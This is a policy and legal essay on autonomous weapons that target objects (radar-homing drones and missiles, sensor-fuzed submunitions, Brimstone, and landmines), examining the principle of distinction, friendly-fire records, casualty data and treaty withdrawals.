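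The hardest cases are radars with both civilian and military uses. In the United States, for example, some long-range radars serve both civil air traffic controllers and the Air Force. The law classes each radar as either a civilian object or a military objective. An air traffic radar that also feeds an air-defence headquarters is a military objective by use if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, even while controllers are guiding airliners with it.

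The attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians. This harm, in the ICRC's view, includes indirect harm that the attacker could reasonably foresee, which here might mean an airliner losing guidance in bad weather. Air traffic control is normally a civilian purpose, so an attacker who is unsure whether the radar has a military role must presume that it does not.

A radar-homing weapon can't distinguish an air traffic radar that is supplying data to a headquarters from one that isn't, because both send out the same pulses. The ICRC has proposed limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. This would exclude air traffic radars, even when a pilot with good intelligence could lawfully bomb them. That seems right, because the weapon can't detect what makes the radar a target.

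Fire-control radars are military by nature, but radars in general are not. A weapon like Harpy can be only as discriminating as the library of radar signatures its users load, so a cautious user would leave out every signature that civilian radars share.

### Switching a radar on

A transmitting radar triggers Harpy, and a radar transmits only because someone has switched it on. A silent fire-control radar is still military by nature and a lawful target, but Harpy can't find it. So even this target profile for objects depends partly on what people do.

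That dependence on the radar's signal mostly counts in the weapon's favour. Unlike an abandoned tank, which can still match a target profile, an abandoned radar stops transmitting. A fire-control radar that is transmitting is almost certainly helping someone find or aim at aircraft, so it is contributing to military action at that moment, and destroying it has an obvious advantage. The signal therefore provides new evidence on both parts of the legal test, well after the user's last chance to judge.

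A radar crew that suspects one of these weapons is overhead can avoid attack by turning the radar off. This also helps the attacker, because the crew can't use the radar to guide missiles while it is off. IAI advertises Harpy for suppressing air defences as well as for destroying them.

Weapons that home on radar signals somewhat complicate the ICRC's contrast between objects and people. One of its main reasons for excluding people is that their status depends on conduct, yet the radar profile works so well because it detects conduct. A better reason for the distinction is that operating a fire-control radar produces a signal that a sensor can measure and that has few innocent explanations, while people carry rifles for many innocent reasons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* relies on similar reasoning when it proposes that a machine hold fire until someone aims at friendly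 troops, since locking a radar on to an aircraft is much like aiming at it.

Even a radar that locks on to an aircraft may be friendly, though. On 24 March 2003, the day after a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, another Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16 over Iraq. The F-16 fired a HARM and damaged the radar, without causing any American casualties, according to Associated Press' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* (2003). US Central Command said that the cause was unclear and that everyone had acted according to their training. Going by the published account, the missile worked properly and hit a radar that was tracking the aircraft, but the radar's signal didn't show which side it belonged to.

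### Missiles that went to the wrong place

The largest group of known errors occurred in the 1991 Gulf War. American forces fired more than 1,000 HARMs, and at least four apparently changed the frequency they were following on the way to Iraqi radars and homed in on American radars instead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* (1991), which reported the Pentagon's final tally. Two hit American ground sites, killing one Marine and wounding three others. The other two exploded near American warships and hurt no one.

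One of those explosions may have been the one near the frigate USS Nicholas on 3 February, which caused light damage. Naval Intelligence Professionals' *H059.1 Desert Storm Part 2 (February 1991)* (2021) describes a stray HARM as a more likely cause than a mine, but a chronology on GulfLINK, an American military website about the war, attributes the damage to a mine.

A HARM also hit an American B-52 bomber during a night raid deep inside Iraq. The crew of an F-4G, an aircraft specialised for attacking air defences, had detected what seemed to be an anti-aircraft gun radar in the bombers' path. According to The War Zone's reconstruction, the F-4G crew fired without first identifying a specific radar. The B-52 had a radar in its tail for aiming its guns, and its signal was in the same general category as those of the Iraqi gun radars. The missile homed on the bomber and blew off much of its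 tail, but the bomber's crew landed in Saudi Arabia.

Other accounts say that the F-4G crew mistook the bomber's radar for an Iraqi one before firing, or that the missile homed on a different radar in the tail, one that warned of approaching missiles. In each version, the problem was that a friendly transmitter resembled a hostile one. The published breakdown of the Pentagon's four cases doesn't include the B-52, so the count was probably incomplete.

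Four or five friendly-fire errors in more than 1,000 launches is a low rate, less than half of one per cent. But the figures exclude any missiles that hit civilian transmitters, or that lost their signal and came down among Iraqi civilians.

During the 1999 Kosovo campaign, a missile that lost its signal landed in a suburb of Sofia, the capital of Bulgaria, about 40 miles beyond the Yugoslav border. On 28 April, a Yugoslav radar locked on to a NATO aircraft, which fired a HARM in self-defence. CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia* quotes NATO's explanation that the radar was then switched off and the missile strayed. The missile destroyed a house, but the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* reports that the house was empty and no one was hurt.

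In June 1999, a British minister told Parliament that six missiles had landed in Bulgaria during the campaign, without injuring anyone, and that NATO admitted responsibility for five (Hansard, 1999). The minister didn't specify their types, so the Sofia missile is the only one of the six that can safely count as an anti-radiation error.

The incidents need different remedies because their causes differ. Better entries in the library might have protected the B-52, but they would not have helped in Sofia, where the missile had apparently lost the signal. The problem there was how far a missile can travel without a signal, so a remedy would have to keep it inside a safe area or make it destroy itself.

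*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that when a reliable weapon hits the wrong object because it matches the weapon's target profile, the mistake is fairly predictable, so any fault lies in how people used the weapon. The argument is persuasive for the B-52, if The War Zone's reconstruction is right, because American forces had their own bomber's radar signature on file. It is less persuasive for missiles that changed target in flight, because a pilot who has correctly chosen an Iraqi radar can prevent that error only by knowing about every similar transmitter within the missile's reach.

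### The people beside the radar

Legally, the target is the radar, but an attack on it may well kill the people operating it. The Tor-M1 air-defence system, for example, carries its radar and operators on the same vehicle, so a weapon that destroys the radar will probably kill the operators too.

Soldiers who operate a fire-control radar are combatants, so an attacker doesn't count their deaths when weighing expected harm against military advantage. Harm to a family living beside the radar does count, as does harm to a civilian technician at the site, unless the technician's work amounts to direct participation in hostilities. Helping to aim missiles at an aircraft almost certainly would.

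The user of a Harpy has to make this estimate before launch for every place where a matching radar might be switched on. That is feasible over a desert or the open sea, but close to guesswork over a city where the enemy parks air-defence vehicles between apartment blocks, even if every radar the weapon finds is a lawful target.

A weapon that detects only radio signals can't recognise crew members who are wounded or surrendering. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, and that a pilot repeatedly strafing a position has almost no way of knowing who is already wounded. That argument is harder to accept when the attacker has chosen a weapon that can't detect people at all. But radar homing provides a partial safeguard, because the signal stops if the first strike destroys the radar. A second Harpy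 then has nothing there to dive at unless another matching radar is transmitting nearby, so it is much less likely than a weapon aimed at people to keep striking the wounded.

Because a radar triggers the strike, Harpy also falls outside the ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Under the proposed rules, an autonomous weapon could lawfully kill a radar operator while attacking her radar, but could not lawfully select her as its target. The question of whether this difference matters morally is even more pressing for vehicles with people inside.

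Under the four test questions, a fire-control radar has a stable status, and destroying it is likely to still bring an advantage because it is transmitting. The status of radars that are military only by use is much less stable, because their role can change without any change in their signal. The sensor can usually identify the type of transmitter, but not who owns it, what it is used for or who and what is nearby. In the documented cases, errors have mostly hit the attacker's own forces, though the missile in Sofia could easily have killed a family. The objection from human dignity hardly arises when the target is a missile in flight, but it can't be dismissed here just because the weapon targets a radar, since even a strike without any error may kill the crew.

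## Weapons that search for military vehicles with people inside

A tank in action has a crew of three or four, and a weapon that destroys the tank will usually kill some or all of them. Since the 1990s, armies have had weapons that find and strike armoured vehicles by themselves. The ICRC lists tanks and armoured personnel carriers as military by nature, so its proposed rules would allow such weapons, within limits on area, duration and surroundings.

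### From shell to strike

A sensor-fuzed munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that releases smaller explosive devices, called submunitions, that each search for a vehicle and fire at it from above. The ICRC counts these munitions as autonomous weapons. Two of the best known, the German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS, are artillery shells that carry two submunitions each. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) describes how they work, and *Quo Vadis after Cluster Munitions* (Wich, 2008) adds details from one of SMArt's makers.

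1. **Release.** A gun crew fires the shell at a place where they expect enemy vehicles. Above that place, the shell ejects its submunitions. SMArt's come down on parachutes. BONUS's have small wings, spin 15 times a second and fall at 45 metres a second.
2. **Scan.** As each submunition spins, its sensors trace a spiral over the ground that tightens as it falls. SMArt starts searching 150 metres up and covers about 35,000 square metres. BONUS covers slightly less, in under four seconds.
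3. **Match.** The second version of BONUS measures an object's heat and uses a laser to measure its shape. It rejects anything too high, too low or too wide, and anything whose heat falls outside the profile. SMArt combines heat with two kinds of millimetre-wave reading, one of them from a small radar.
4. **Strike.** At the first match, an explosive charge folds a metal dish into a slug and drives it through the vehicle's roof, where the armour is usually thinnest, at about two kilometres a second.
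5. **Self-destruction.** If nothing matches, the submunition blows itself up. If that fails, its battery runs down and leaves it unable to fire.

A circle of 35,000 square metres is only about 210 metres across, and the shell's flight and search together probably take no more than a minute or two. So the gun crew, unlike the user of a Harpy, knows roughly where and when any strike will happen. A commander with good information about what is inside that circle can judge nearly every possible strike beforehand, as the ICRC requires.

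She may not be able to rely much on the profile. Jenzen-Jones notes that recent models distinguish military from civilian vehicles better, but the older ones still in service have only a limited ability to do so.

The combat record doesn't settle how often these weapons make mistakes. In Iraq in 2003, the US Army fired 108 SADARM shells, an American equivalent of SMArt with two submunitions each, and counted 48 vehicles destroyed. That is fewer than one vehicle for every four submunitions, and the count doesn't show whether any of the other submunitions hit a wreck or a civilian truck. SMArt has since reached the war in Ukraine, as The Armourer's Bench's *Top Attack SMArt155 In Ukraine* describes.

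### Why the cluster munition ban exempts them

Traditional cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. The treaty text from the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) forbids member states to use, make, stockpile or transfer them. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition that meets all of these conditions:

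- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- The design of each submunition is to detect and engage "a single target object".
- Each submunition has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each submunition has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs out.

Jenzen-Jones finds that SMArt, BONUS and SADARM qualify. The American CBU-105 bomb doesn't, because it releases 40 submunitions that weigh only 3.4 kilograms each. The limits on number and weight are somewhat arbitrary, since a shell can legally carry two BONUS submunitions but a bomb could not carry ten.

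The conditions on self-destruction and deactivation address the danger of unexploded submunitions more directly. According to Janes' *New serial production of SMArt 155 slated for 2024*, SMArt's makers cite German Army trials in which fewer than 1 per cent of submunitions failed to explode. Jenzen-Jones warns that makers' test figures may not hold in battle.

The condition about a single target object matters most here, because it makes a submunition's ability to find its own target a reason for allowing it. That is sensible if the alternative is a bomblet that hits whatever is underneath. But the condition is much less strict than the rule of distinction. The convention doesn't define "target object" or require the object to be military, so a submunition that reliably found one vehicle at a time, but could not tell an army truck from a farmer's, would still meet the condition. Even when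 a weapon is exempt from the cluster munition ban, whoever fires it must obey the ordinary rules on attacks.

### Brimstone and the school bus

Brimstone is a British missile that fast jets fire at armoured vehicles. The Royal Air Force (RAF) wanted a weapon that could find tanks by itself, so that crews would not have to stay near Soviet-style air defences to guide it. The missile entered service in 2005.

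*The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by an RAF squadron leader, describes the missile's search mode. The settings include the target's expected position, the points where the missile starts and stops searching, and the point where it destroys itself if it has found nothing. Inside the search area, the missile's radar detects and classifies objects, looking for tanks, armoured carriers, self-propelled guns and air-defence vehicles. When a salvo is fired at a column, each missile can attack a different vehicle.

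The missile could distinguish a tank from a truck, according to the British defence website Think Defence. In Iraq and Afghanistan, however, British forces were fighting insurgents who drove ordinary vehicles among civilians. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* explains that a school bus full of children looks much the same on radar as a pickup truck full of insurgents. The rules of engagement required a person to watch each attack until impact, which ruled out the search mode. In 2008 the RAF introduced a version with an added laser seeker, so that a person could mark the target.

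This restriction lasted for years in some wars. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Lethal autonomous weapons* (2016) reports that over Syria and Iraq, crews had to identify the target visually and lock on before launch. But in Libya, on 15 September 2011, RAF Tornados fired about two dozen Brimstones together at a concentration of armoured vehicles near Sebha. The missiles used radar to steer to separate targets, and observers saw seven or eight vehicles burning. The American think tank CSIS lists no reported collateral damage.

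The attack at Sebha is encouraging, but it is a single case, and NATO had already located the target. Defense Media Network also gives a 98 per cent success rate for Brimstone in Libya, but most of those shots were probably laser-guided, since the RAF had used only laser guidance in combat before Sebha.

The missile's radar had much the same limitations in Afghanistan as in Libya. The important difference was who else was likely to be in the search area. The RAF's practice therefore supports the ICRC's proposed limits on the surroundings in which a weapon is used at least as strongly as it supports the ICRC's proposed limits on the type of target.

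The search mode is also still current. MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2023) offers fire-and-forget attacks on several targets at once. In RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, the air-power researcher Justin Bronk says that the first version, which experts believe Britain has supplied to Ukraine, can search for vehicles in an assigned grid. British policy may be loosening too. MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026) reports that, under a government plan of June 2026, some future weapons would strike without a person authorising each strike.

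### Is the target the tank or its crew?

The people who make and use these weapons know that vehicles have crews. In the last slides of a presentation, Mulholland addresses anyone "considering a career operating for an opposing force inside an armoured vehicle" and shows a tank still burning eight hours after a Brimstone hit it. Wich advertises SMArt's dramatic effect behind the armour, where the crew sits.

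Defenders of the distinction between objects and people reply that the vehicle is the target and the deaths are secondary. A 2019 German army paper described by Article 36 takes this approach, raising particular concerns about autonomous weapons intended primarily for use against people and excluding those intended primarily for use against objects such as tanks and ships. Canning's preference for targeting the bow rather than the archer rests on the same idea.

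This argument has some merit. A SMArt submunition will strike an empty tank as readily as an occupied one, and it won't follow a crew who have climbed out and run. The attacker would usually be satisfied if the crew escaped, because the tank would be destroyed.

The objection is that this only changes how the killing is described. An enemy tank crew, like a radar crew, are combatants, so the attacker may kill them deliberately and need not weigh their deaths against the military gain. Calling their deaths secondary therefore doesn't affect whether the attack is lawful under the existing rules, but under the ICRC's proposal it moves the weapon from the prohibited category to the permitted one. The ICRC acknowledges, in a passage that Article 36 quotes, that weapons aimed at objects can kill the people inside.

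The reply is more persuasive for some vehicles than for others. A tank's gun and armour are good reasons to destroy it whoever is inside. An armoured personnel carrier matters largely because of the soldiers in the back. An attacker would achieve much less by hitting it after they had got out, so it is hard to believe that those soldiers' deaths are secondary.

Some warheads triggered by vehicles are also designed to hit people. The CBU-105's submunitions, for example, surround their main slug with 16 smaller ones, which widen the lethal area against unarmoured vehicles and people nearby. A ban on weapons "designed or used" to attack people directly might cover such warheads, depending on whether "directly" refers to what triggers the weapon or to what its users want it to do. The first reading would be easier to enforce because states can test a weapon's target profile but not its users'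 intentions.

A better argument for treating vehicles differently is that a vehicle provides fairly good evidence about the people inside, whom the weapon cannot see. Someone inside a working enemy tank is almost certainly a combatant. Being in the tank is better evidence of that than carrying a rifle or even wearing a uniform, which some drones might use to recognise soldiers. This argument doesn't require pretending that the crew's deaths are a side effect, but it fails whenever the vehicle is a poor guide to who is inside or what they are doing.

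### When the vehicle is a poor guide

The table compares the legal position with what the sensors of a weapon like SMArt, BONUS or Brimstone in search mode can detect.

| Vehicle | What the law requires | What the sensor detects |
|---|---|---|
| Tank with a surrendering crew | Attackers must spare the crew once they clearly express an intention to surrender, provided they stop fighting and don't try to escape | A tank |
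| Abandoned tank | Attackers may destroy it only if this still brings a definite military advantage | The shape of a tank, perhaps without a hot engine |
| Captured tank | Its status depends on who now holds it | The type of tank, but not its owner |
| Armoured ambulance | Attackers must not strike it unless it loses protection through acts harmful to them, normally after a warning | An armoured carrier |
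| Army truck of a civilian model | Attackers must do everything feasible to check that it is a military objective | A truck |
| Carrier moving wounded or prisoners | Attackers must not target people who are hors de combat, or a vehicle assigned only to moving the wounded | An armoured carrier |

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that machines can already recognise signs of surrender such as raised hands and discarded weapons. Even if they can, a sensor that looks for the heat and outline of a vehicle will not detect these signs. The article also argues that the law judges attackers on the information available to them. This is a reasonable defence if a tank crew surrender while the shell is in the air, since an ordinary shell would kill them too. It is weaker if the attacker could have used a laser-guided Brimstone, because the person watching might see a white flag and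 move the laser off the tank.

An abandoned tank that is intact and that the enemy could soon recover is probably still a military objective, but a burnt-out hull isn't. A wreck's cold engine may keep it from matching the weapon's heat profile, although sunlight also warms metal. Stationary vehicles can be targets too, and American commanders in Iraq asked for SADARM specifically to destroy them.

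Limiting how long the weapon is active doesn't help much with wrecks, because they were already wrecks before anyone fired. Recent information about the area helps more. Hitting a wreck usually just wastes a shell, but it could harm someone sheltering in it or stripping it for scrap.

If both sides use the same model of tank, or one side has captured the other's tanks, the weapon's target profile can't tell them apart, and the attacker is likely to kill friendly troops. The latest version of the SPBE, a Russian submunition, can work with an identification friend or foe system, according to Jenzen-Jones. That would help, but a missing reply doesn't prove that a vehicle is hostile, as the friendly-fire loss of the British Tornado showed.

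Ambulances are the most serious case. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects vehicles carrying the wounded or medical equipment, but several armies build armoured ambulances on the same hull as their troop carriers. A person looking through a good camera could see a red cross painted on the side, but the cross doesn't change the vehicle's outline or, to any useful degree, its heat.

An ambulance can match a troop carrier's profile, but nobody may attack it. Its protected status doesn't change between the shell being fired and the slug hitting, so the failure is entirely one of detection. Keeping civilians out of the area doesn't solve this, because ambulances go where soldiers are fighting. Limiting the profile to tanks would avoid most of the problem, but it would let enemy troop carriers through.

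A truck that an army owns permanently is arguably military by nature, unlike a requisitioned one, but the sensor can't distinguish either from a civilian truck of the same model. There is also some commercial pressure to widen the target profile. Wich promoted SMArt as a replacement for older cluster shells, effective against lightly armoured targets as well as heavy tanks. Jenzen-Jones notes that some sensor-fuzed munitions may accept unarmoured vehicles as targets. As the profile widens from tanks towards trucks, it matches more civilian traffic.

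A troop carrier may take soldiers to the front and bring casualties back an hour later. If its army assigns it solely to moving the wounded, even temporarily, it is a protected medical transport for that time. If it also carries ammunition or soldiers fit to fight, it remains a military objective. Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must then weigh harm to the wounded inside as it would harm to civilians.

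Prisoners in an enemy carrier are probably the attacker's own soldiers. Their captors must move them away from the fighting and may not use them as a shield, but their presence doesn't make the carrier a civilian object. Human control offers only modest protection in these cases, because a pilot can't see through the armour either. But a pilot may notice stretcher-bearers loading the vehicle, which a sensor set to detect only carriers will miss.

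A working tank will almost always remain a military target during the few seconds that a shell searches, though whether its crew is protected may change. The same cannot be assumed for an anti-vehicle mine, which can wait for months. The sensors can pick out heavy armour fairly well, but they cannot tell who owns a vehicle, whether it has medical markings or who is inside. An error may waste a shell on a wreck, or it may kill friendly troops, medics and their patients, or a family in a truck. Even a correct strike normally kills people on the basis of a pre-set description. If killing people this way offends their dignity, it is hard to see why the armour around them should make much difference.

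## Landmines, and the ban on those set off by a person

Landmines are the one kind of autonomous weapon for which most governments have already agreed to treat people and objects differently. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 bans mines that a person sets off but not mines that a vehicle sets off. Its record is evidence of how well such a distinction protects civilians and whether states keep to it when they feel threatened.

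### Weight as a target profile

In the simplest mines, the load needed to set off the pressure plate is the whole target profile. It is often between 5 and 15 kilograms for an anti-personnel mine, so a footstep is enough. It is usually well over 100 kilograms for an anti-vehicle mine, so most people could walk across one unharmed. Some mines use other triggers, such as a tripwire, a rod that a vehicle's hull pushes over, or a sensor that reacts to a large mass of metal.

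Load is a very loose criterion for identifying a soldier or a tank. A five-year-old child weighs about 18 kilograms, which is more than enough to set off many anti-personnel mines. A family car weighing 1,400 kilograms puts about 350 kilograms on each wheel, enough to set off many anti-vehicle mines, and a bus puts several times as much on each wheel. A higher threshold spares pedestrians, but no threshold lets a loaded bus pass and still stops an army truck.

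### A ban for one kind, looser rules for the other

The convention defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and able to incapacitate, injure or kill. Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mine* gives the full text. Members of the convention promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer such mines "under any circumstances". The ICRC later adapted the convention's definition for its proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

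The ban depends on what sets the mine off. A soldier who watches a path and detonates a mine by hand when enemy troops appear does not break the convention, but he breaks it if he fits a tripwire to the same mine and walks away. This distinction is close to the one between a weapon that a person fires and an autonomous one.

The ban exempts anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which detonate the mine if someone tries to move or disarm it. These devices react to a person, so the exemption allows an anti-vehicle mine to kill people who tamper with it, on the assumption that they are probably enemy engineers. But they could also be humanitarian deminers or curious children.

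The word "designed" leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers an anti-vehicle mine so sensitive that a person can set it off too. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a network of organisations that shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize, goes by what can set a mine off. The ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) treats improvised mines that a person can set off as banned, even if a vehicle can set them off too. That seems the better reading because it is easier to enforce.

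States outside the convention may still be bound by Amended Protocol II, the 1996 CCW agreement on mines. The protocol also covers anti-vehicle mines, but *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that it regulates mines without banning them. Its definition of an anti-personnel mine, reproduced in UNMAS's *Amended Protocol II*, adds the word "primarily", so the mine must be "primarily designed" for a person to set off. A government could use that word to justify keeping a mine that is mainly for vehicles but also explodes under people. Austria tried to rule out that reading with a 1998 declaration, recorded in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, that "primarily" refers only to vehicle mines with anti-handling devices.

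| Question | Anti-personnel mines | Anti-vehicle mines |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Mine Ban Convention allow them? | No | Yes |
| Under Amended Protocol II, must a metal detector be able to find them? | Yes | No |
| Must hand-laid mines destroy and deactivate themselves, or lie in a fenced, marked and monitored area? | Yes | No |
| Must mines scattered by aircraft or artillery destroy and deactivate themselves? | Yes | Only as far as feasible |

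The general duties to take precautions and to clear mines after the fighting, among others, apply to both kinds of mine. In 2006, CCW members discussed stricter rules for anti-vehicle mines. According to a text from those talks published by UNODA, the most controversial issues were whether detectors must be able to find the mines and how long the mines may stay active. The talks produced no new protocol, so the rules for anti-vehicle mines are looser on both issues, which are the ones that matter most to civilians after a war.

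### Who sets them off

ICBL's latest count, published in November 2026, found that mines and leftover munitions killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025. About 84 per cent were civilians, and half of those were children, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The total was 10 per cent higher than in 2024, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by the mine-clearance charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian news report, puts the number of deaths at 1,955 or more.

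These totals include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs, which have no target profile at all. ICBL's figures for 2024 separate the devices.

| Device | Killed or injured in 2024 | Known to be children |
|---|---|---|
| Factory-made anti-personnel mines | 1,540 | 238 |
| Improvised mines | 2,077 | 283 |
| Anti-vehicle mines | 157 | 8 |
| Mines of unspecified type | 761 | 142 |
| Cluster munition remnants | 58 | 22 |
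| Other leftover munitions | 1,431 | 945 |
| Unidentified | 255 | 63 |

Anti-vehicle mines caused about a tenth as many casualties as factory-made anti-personnel mines. This is some evidence that aiming mines at vehicles reduces casualties, and the mechanism is clear, because a farmer who steps on an anti-vehicle mine usually won't set it off.

But the gap is probably smaller than it looks. No one has a reliable count of how many mines of each kind are in the ground, so the figures don't show how dangerous each kind is per mine. Some of the 761 casualties from unspecified mines may belong in the anti-vehicle row. Improvised mines, the largest category, are also hard to classify. ICBL believes that a person can set off most of them, but investigators usually can't work out afterwards how sensitive a trigger was. Many lie on roads. In Nigeria's Borno state, roadside bombs became such a problem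 that MAG gave safety training to commercial drivers.

Civilians made up 90 per cent of the 2024 casualties whose status ICBL knew, but this figure covers every device in the table and can't be read as the share for anti-vehicle mines. It is probably also too high, because armies at war tend not to publish their losses to mines. For Ukraine, ICBL counted 293 casualties in 2024, hardly more than the 283 that the UN human rights office recorded in its reporting on civilians. Russia has used mines so heavily in the war that they must have injured many more soldiers than the difference between these counts.

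The count of civilian victims, by contrast, is probably too low. In June 2026, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) listed 745 casualties for Myanmar, based on a single source. By November, using more sources, ICBL had counted 1,891.

So the newest figures are not enough to work out what proportion of anti-vehicle mine victims are civilians. Some are, since at least eight of the 157 casualties were children. This is to be expected, because the mine's target profile fits anything heavy that uses the road, including buses, tractors and aid trucks, even if whoever lays the mine is thinking of tanks. A bus may have 40 people in it, so a single error can harm more people than one with an anti-personnel mine.

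So aiming at objects does not by itself protect civilians. The ICRC's proposed rule for autonomous weapons would allow them to target only objects that are military by nature, and a mine set off by anything over 150 kilograms does not single out such objects. An anti-vehicle mine could meet that standard only on ground where no civilian will drive for as long as the mine works. Someone defending a closed military road might be able to guarantee that for a week, but hardly anyone could guarantee it for ten years.

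### Two reasons for the ban

The case for banning anti-personnel mines is that the trigger can't distinguish soldiers from civilians and that the mines keep working for decades. The convention's preamble, reprinted by National Academies Press, refers to the principle of distinction and to the harm mines do for years after they are laid.

Neither claim alone explains the Mine Ban Convention. It bans even anti-personnel mines that destroy themselves, which governments could have exempted if their only concern had been that mines last for decades. Amended Protocol II had taken that approach a year earlier. Its technical standards require at least 90 per cent of self-destructing anti-personnel mines to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allow no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. But the Convention does not ban most anti-vehicle mines, as it should have if governments had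 been concerned only about the poor trigger. They probably stopped where they did partly because armies cared more about keeping mines that stop tanks.

A landmine with a pressure plate is indiscriminate because it measures weight, which can't distinguish a civilian from a soldier. The ICBL calls landmines inherently indiscriminate for a broader reason, that nobody can lay one for a specific person. That reason is too broad, because it would also make the Phalanx indiscriminate. Nobody chooses a specific missile before switching the Phalanx on.

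Recent casualties support both claims. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, as people went home after the fall of the Assad government. Many were presumably victims of weapons left from fighting that had ended. But people are also setting off new mines, which can hit the wrong person within a week of being laid. ICBL attributes the recent rise in casualties mainly to new contamination, especially in Myanmar, Syria and Ukraine. Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines rose from 439 in 2020 to 1,540 in 2024.

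The argument about decades is weak for most other autonomous weapons. A Harpy runs out of fuel within hours, and a SMArt submunition searches the ground for seconds. The argument would apply to a gun that guards a border on mains power for years, but a commander can turn that gun off when refugees approach or the war ends, which nobody can do with a field of buried pressure plates.

The argument about discrimination applies to any weapon whose sensors are as poor at telling people apart as a pressure plate. It applies fully to a gun that fires at every human shape, because children have human shapes too. It is harder to say how far it applies to a weapon that can recognise uniforms or rifles, and the question can't be settled from the history of mines. Governments wrote the convention when the available triggers were things like plates and tripwires, so they didn't have to decide whether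 to give up a trigger that was good at picking out soldiers.

The convention as worded would also ban that mine, because its definition makes no exception for better sensors. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons can fairly cite this as a precedent for a simple rule that doesn't depend on technical performance, but it isn't evidence that governments considered good sensors and rejected them.

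### The withdrawals

Five countries near Russia have left the convention, the first members to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August. The convention requires six months' notice, so the three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated that they will make anti-personnel mines.

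The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said in March 2025 that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister said his country faced no immediate military threat but wanted more versatile ways to prepare for changes in its security.

Their own armed forces had recently been much less keen to leave the treaty. ICBL quotes the commander of Latvia's forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, who opposed leaving in January 2024. He said the army had more efficient modern weapons, landmines did not work well against mechanised infantry, and watching minefields around the clock would take a lot of people. In December 2024, Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that there was currently no military need to withdraw. The Finnish Defence Forces had said in 2022 that they did not regard anti-personnel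 mines as a critical capability. The security situation may have worsened after these statements, but the ministers made their recommendation only three months after the Estonian one.

Ukraine is a member too, and a country that is at war when its notice period ends cannot leave until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the Mine Ban Convention instead of withdrawing. Its government argues that Russia's invasion is a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify suspending some treaties under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. ICBL replies, persuasively, that the Mine Ban Convention applies in all circumstances, and that an invasion is the kind of circumstance its members agreed to cover. ICBL also claims that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out Ukraine's argument during a war. This claim is weaker, because Article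 73 only leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects treaties. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports growing signs that Ukraine has used anti-personnel mines, though the scale is unclear.

The United States has never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but in June 2022 the Biden administration announced it would not export or transfer anti-personnel mines, or help others use them outside the Korean Peninsula. In November 2024 it said it would send some to Ukraine. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said Russian troops were now advancing on foot ahead of their vehicles. American officials also stressed that the mines were battery-powered and would stop working within about two weeks. The ICBL points out that the transfer contradicted the 2022 policy and seemed to reverse an export moratorium dating from 1992.

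The American assurance about batteries addresses the objection that mines last for decades, but not the objection that they can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. Some critics of the European withdrawals have also relied mainly on the first objection. Mark Hiznay, an editor of Landmine Monitor, said in its press release (2025) that clearing mined land can take decades and enormous resources. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, went further, rejecting the idea that any anti-personnel mine is safe.

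### Mines as a precedent

The ministers asked for flexibility in the face of a dangerous neighbour. They did not argue that mines had become better at distinguishing soldiers from civilians, so the withdrawals do not show that the reasons for the ban were wrong.

The convention still has 162 members, including Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which joined in 2025 and 2026. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Governments have also been able to apply the convention's definition, sorting their stocks into banned and permitted mines by how each is set off. The definition is therefore still a useful precedent for drafting a rule on autonomous weapons.

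The convention is now much weaker evidence that a ban would last. The five governments left to regain a weapon that three of their armies had recently called unnecessary. If an army came to see autonomous weapons as essential against infantry, the pressure to leave a treaty banning them would be stronger. Several of the countries with the largest armed forces, including the United States, Russia, China and India, never accepted the mine ban.

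The five states leaving the ban are still bound by Amended Protocol II, so any hand-laid anti-personnel mines they use must self-destruct or lie in a fenced, marked and monitored area. The fence is meant to keep civilians away from a trigger that can't recognise them, much as C-RAM relies on flight data to keep its fire away from airliners. It is a reasonable safeguard on a quiet border. But these minefields are intended for an invasion, and the protocol excuses a state from maintaining the fence if enemy action forces it out of the area.

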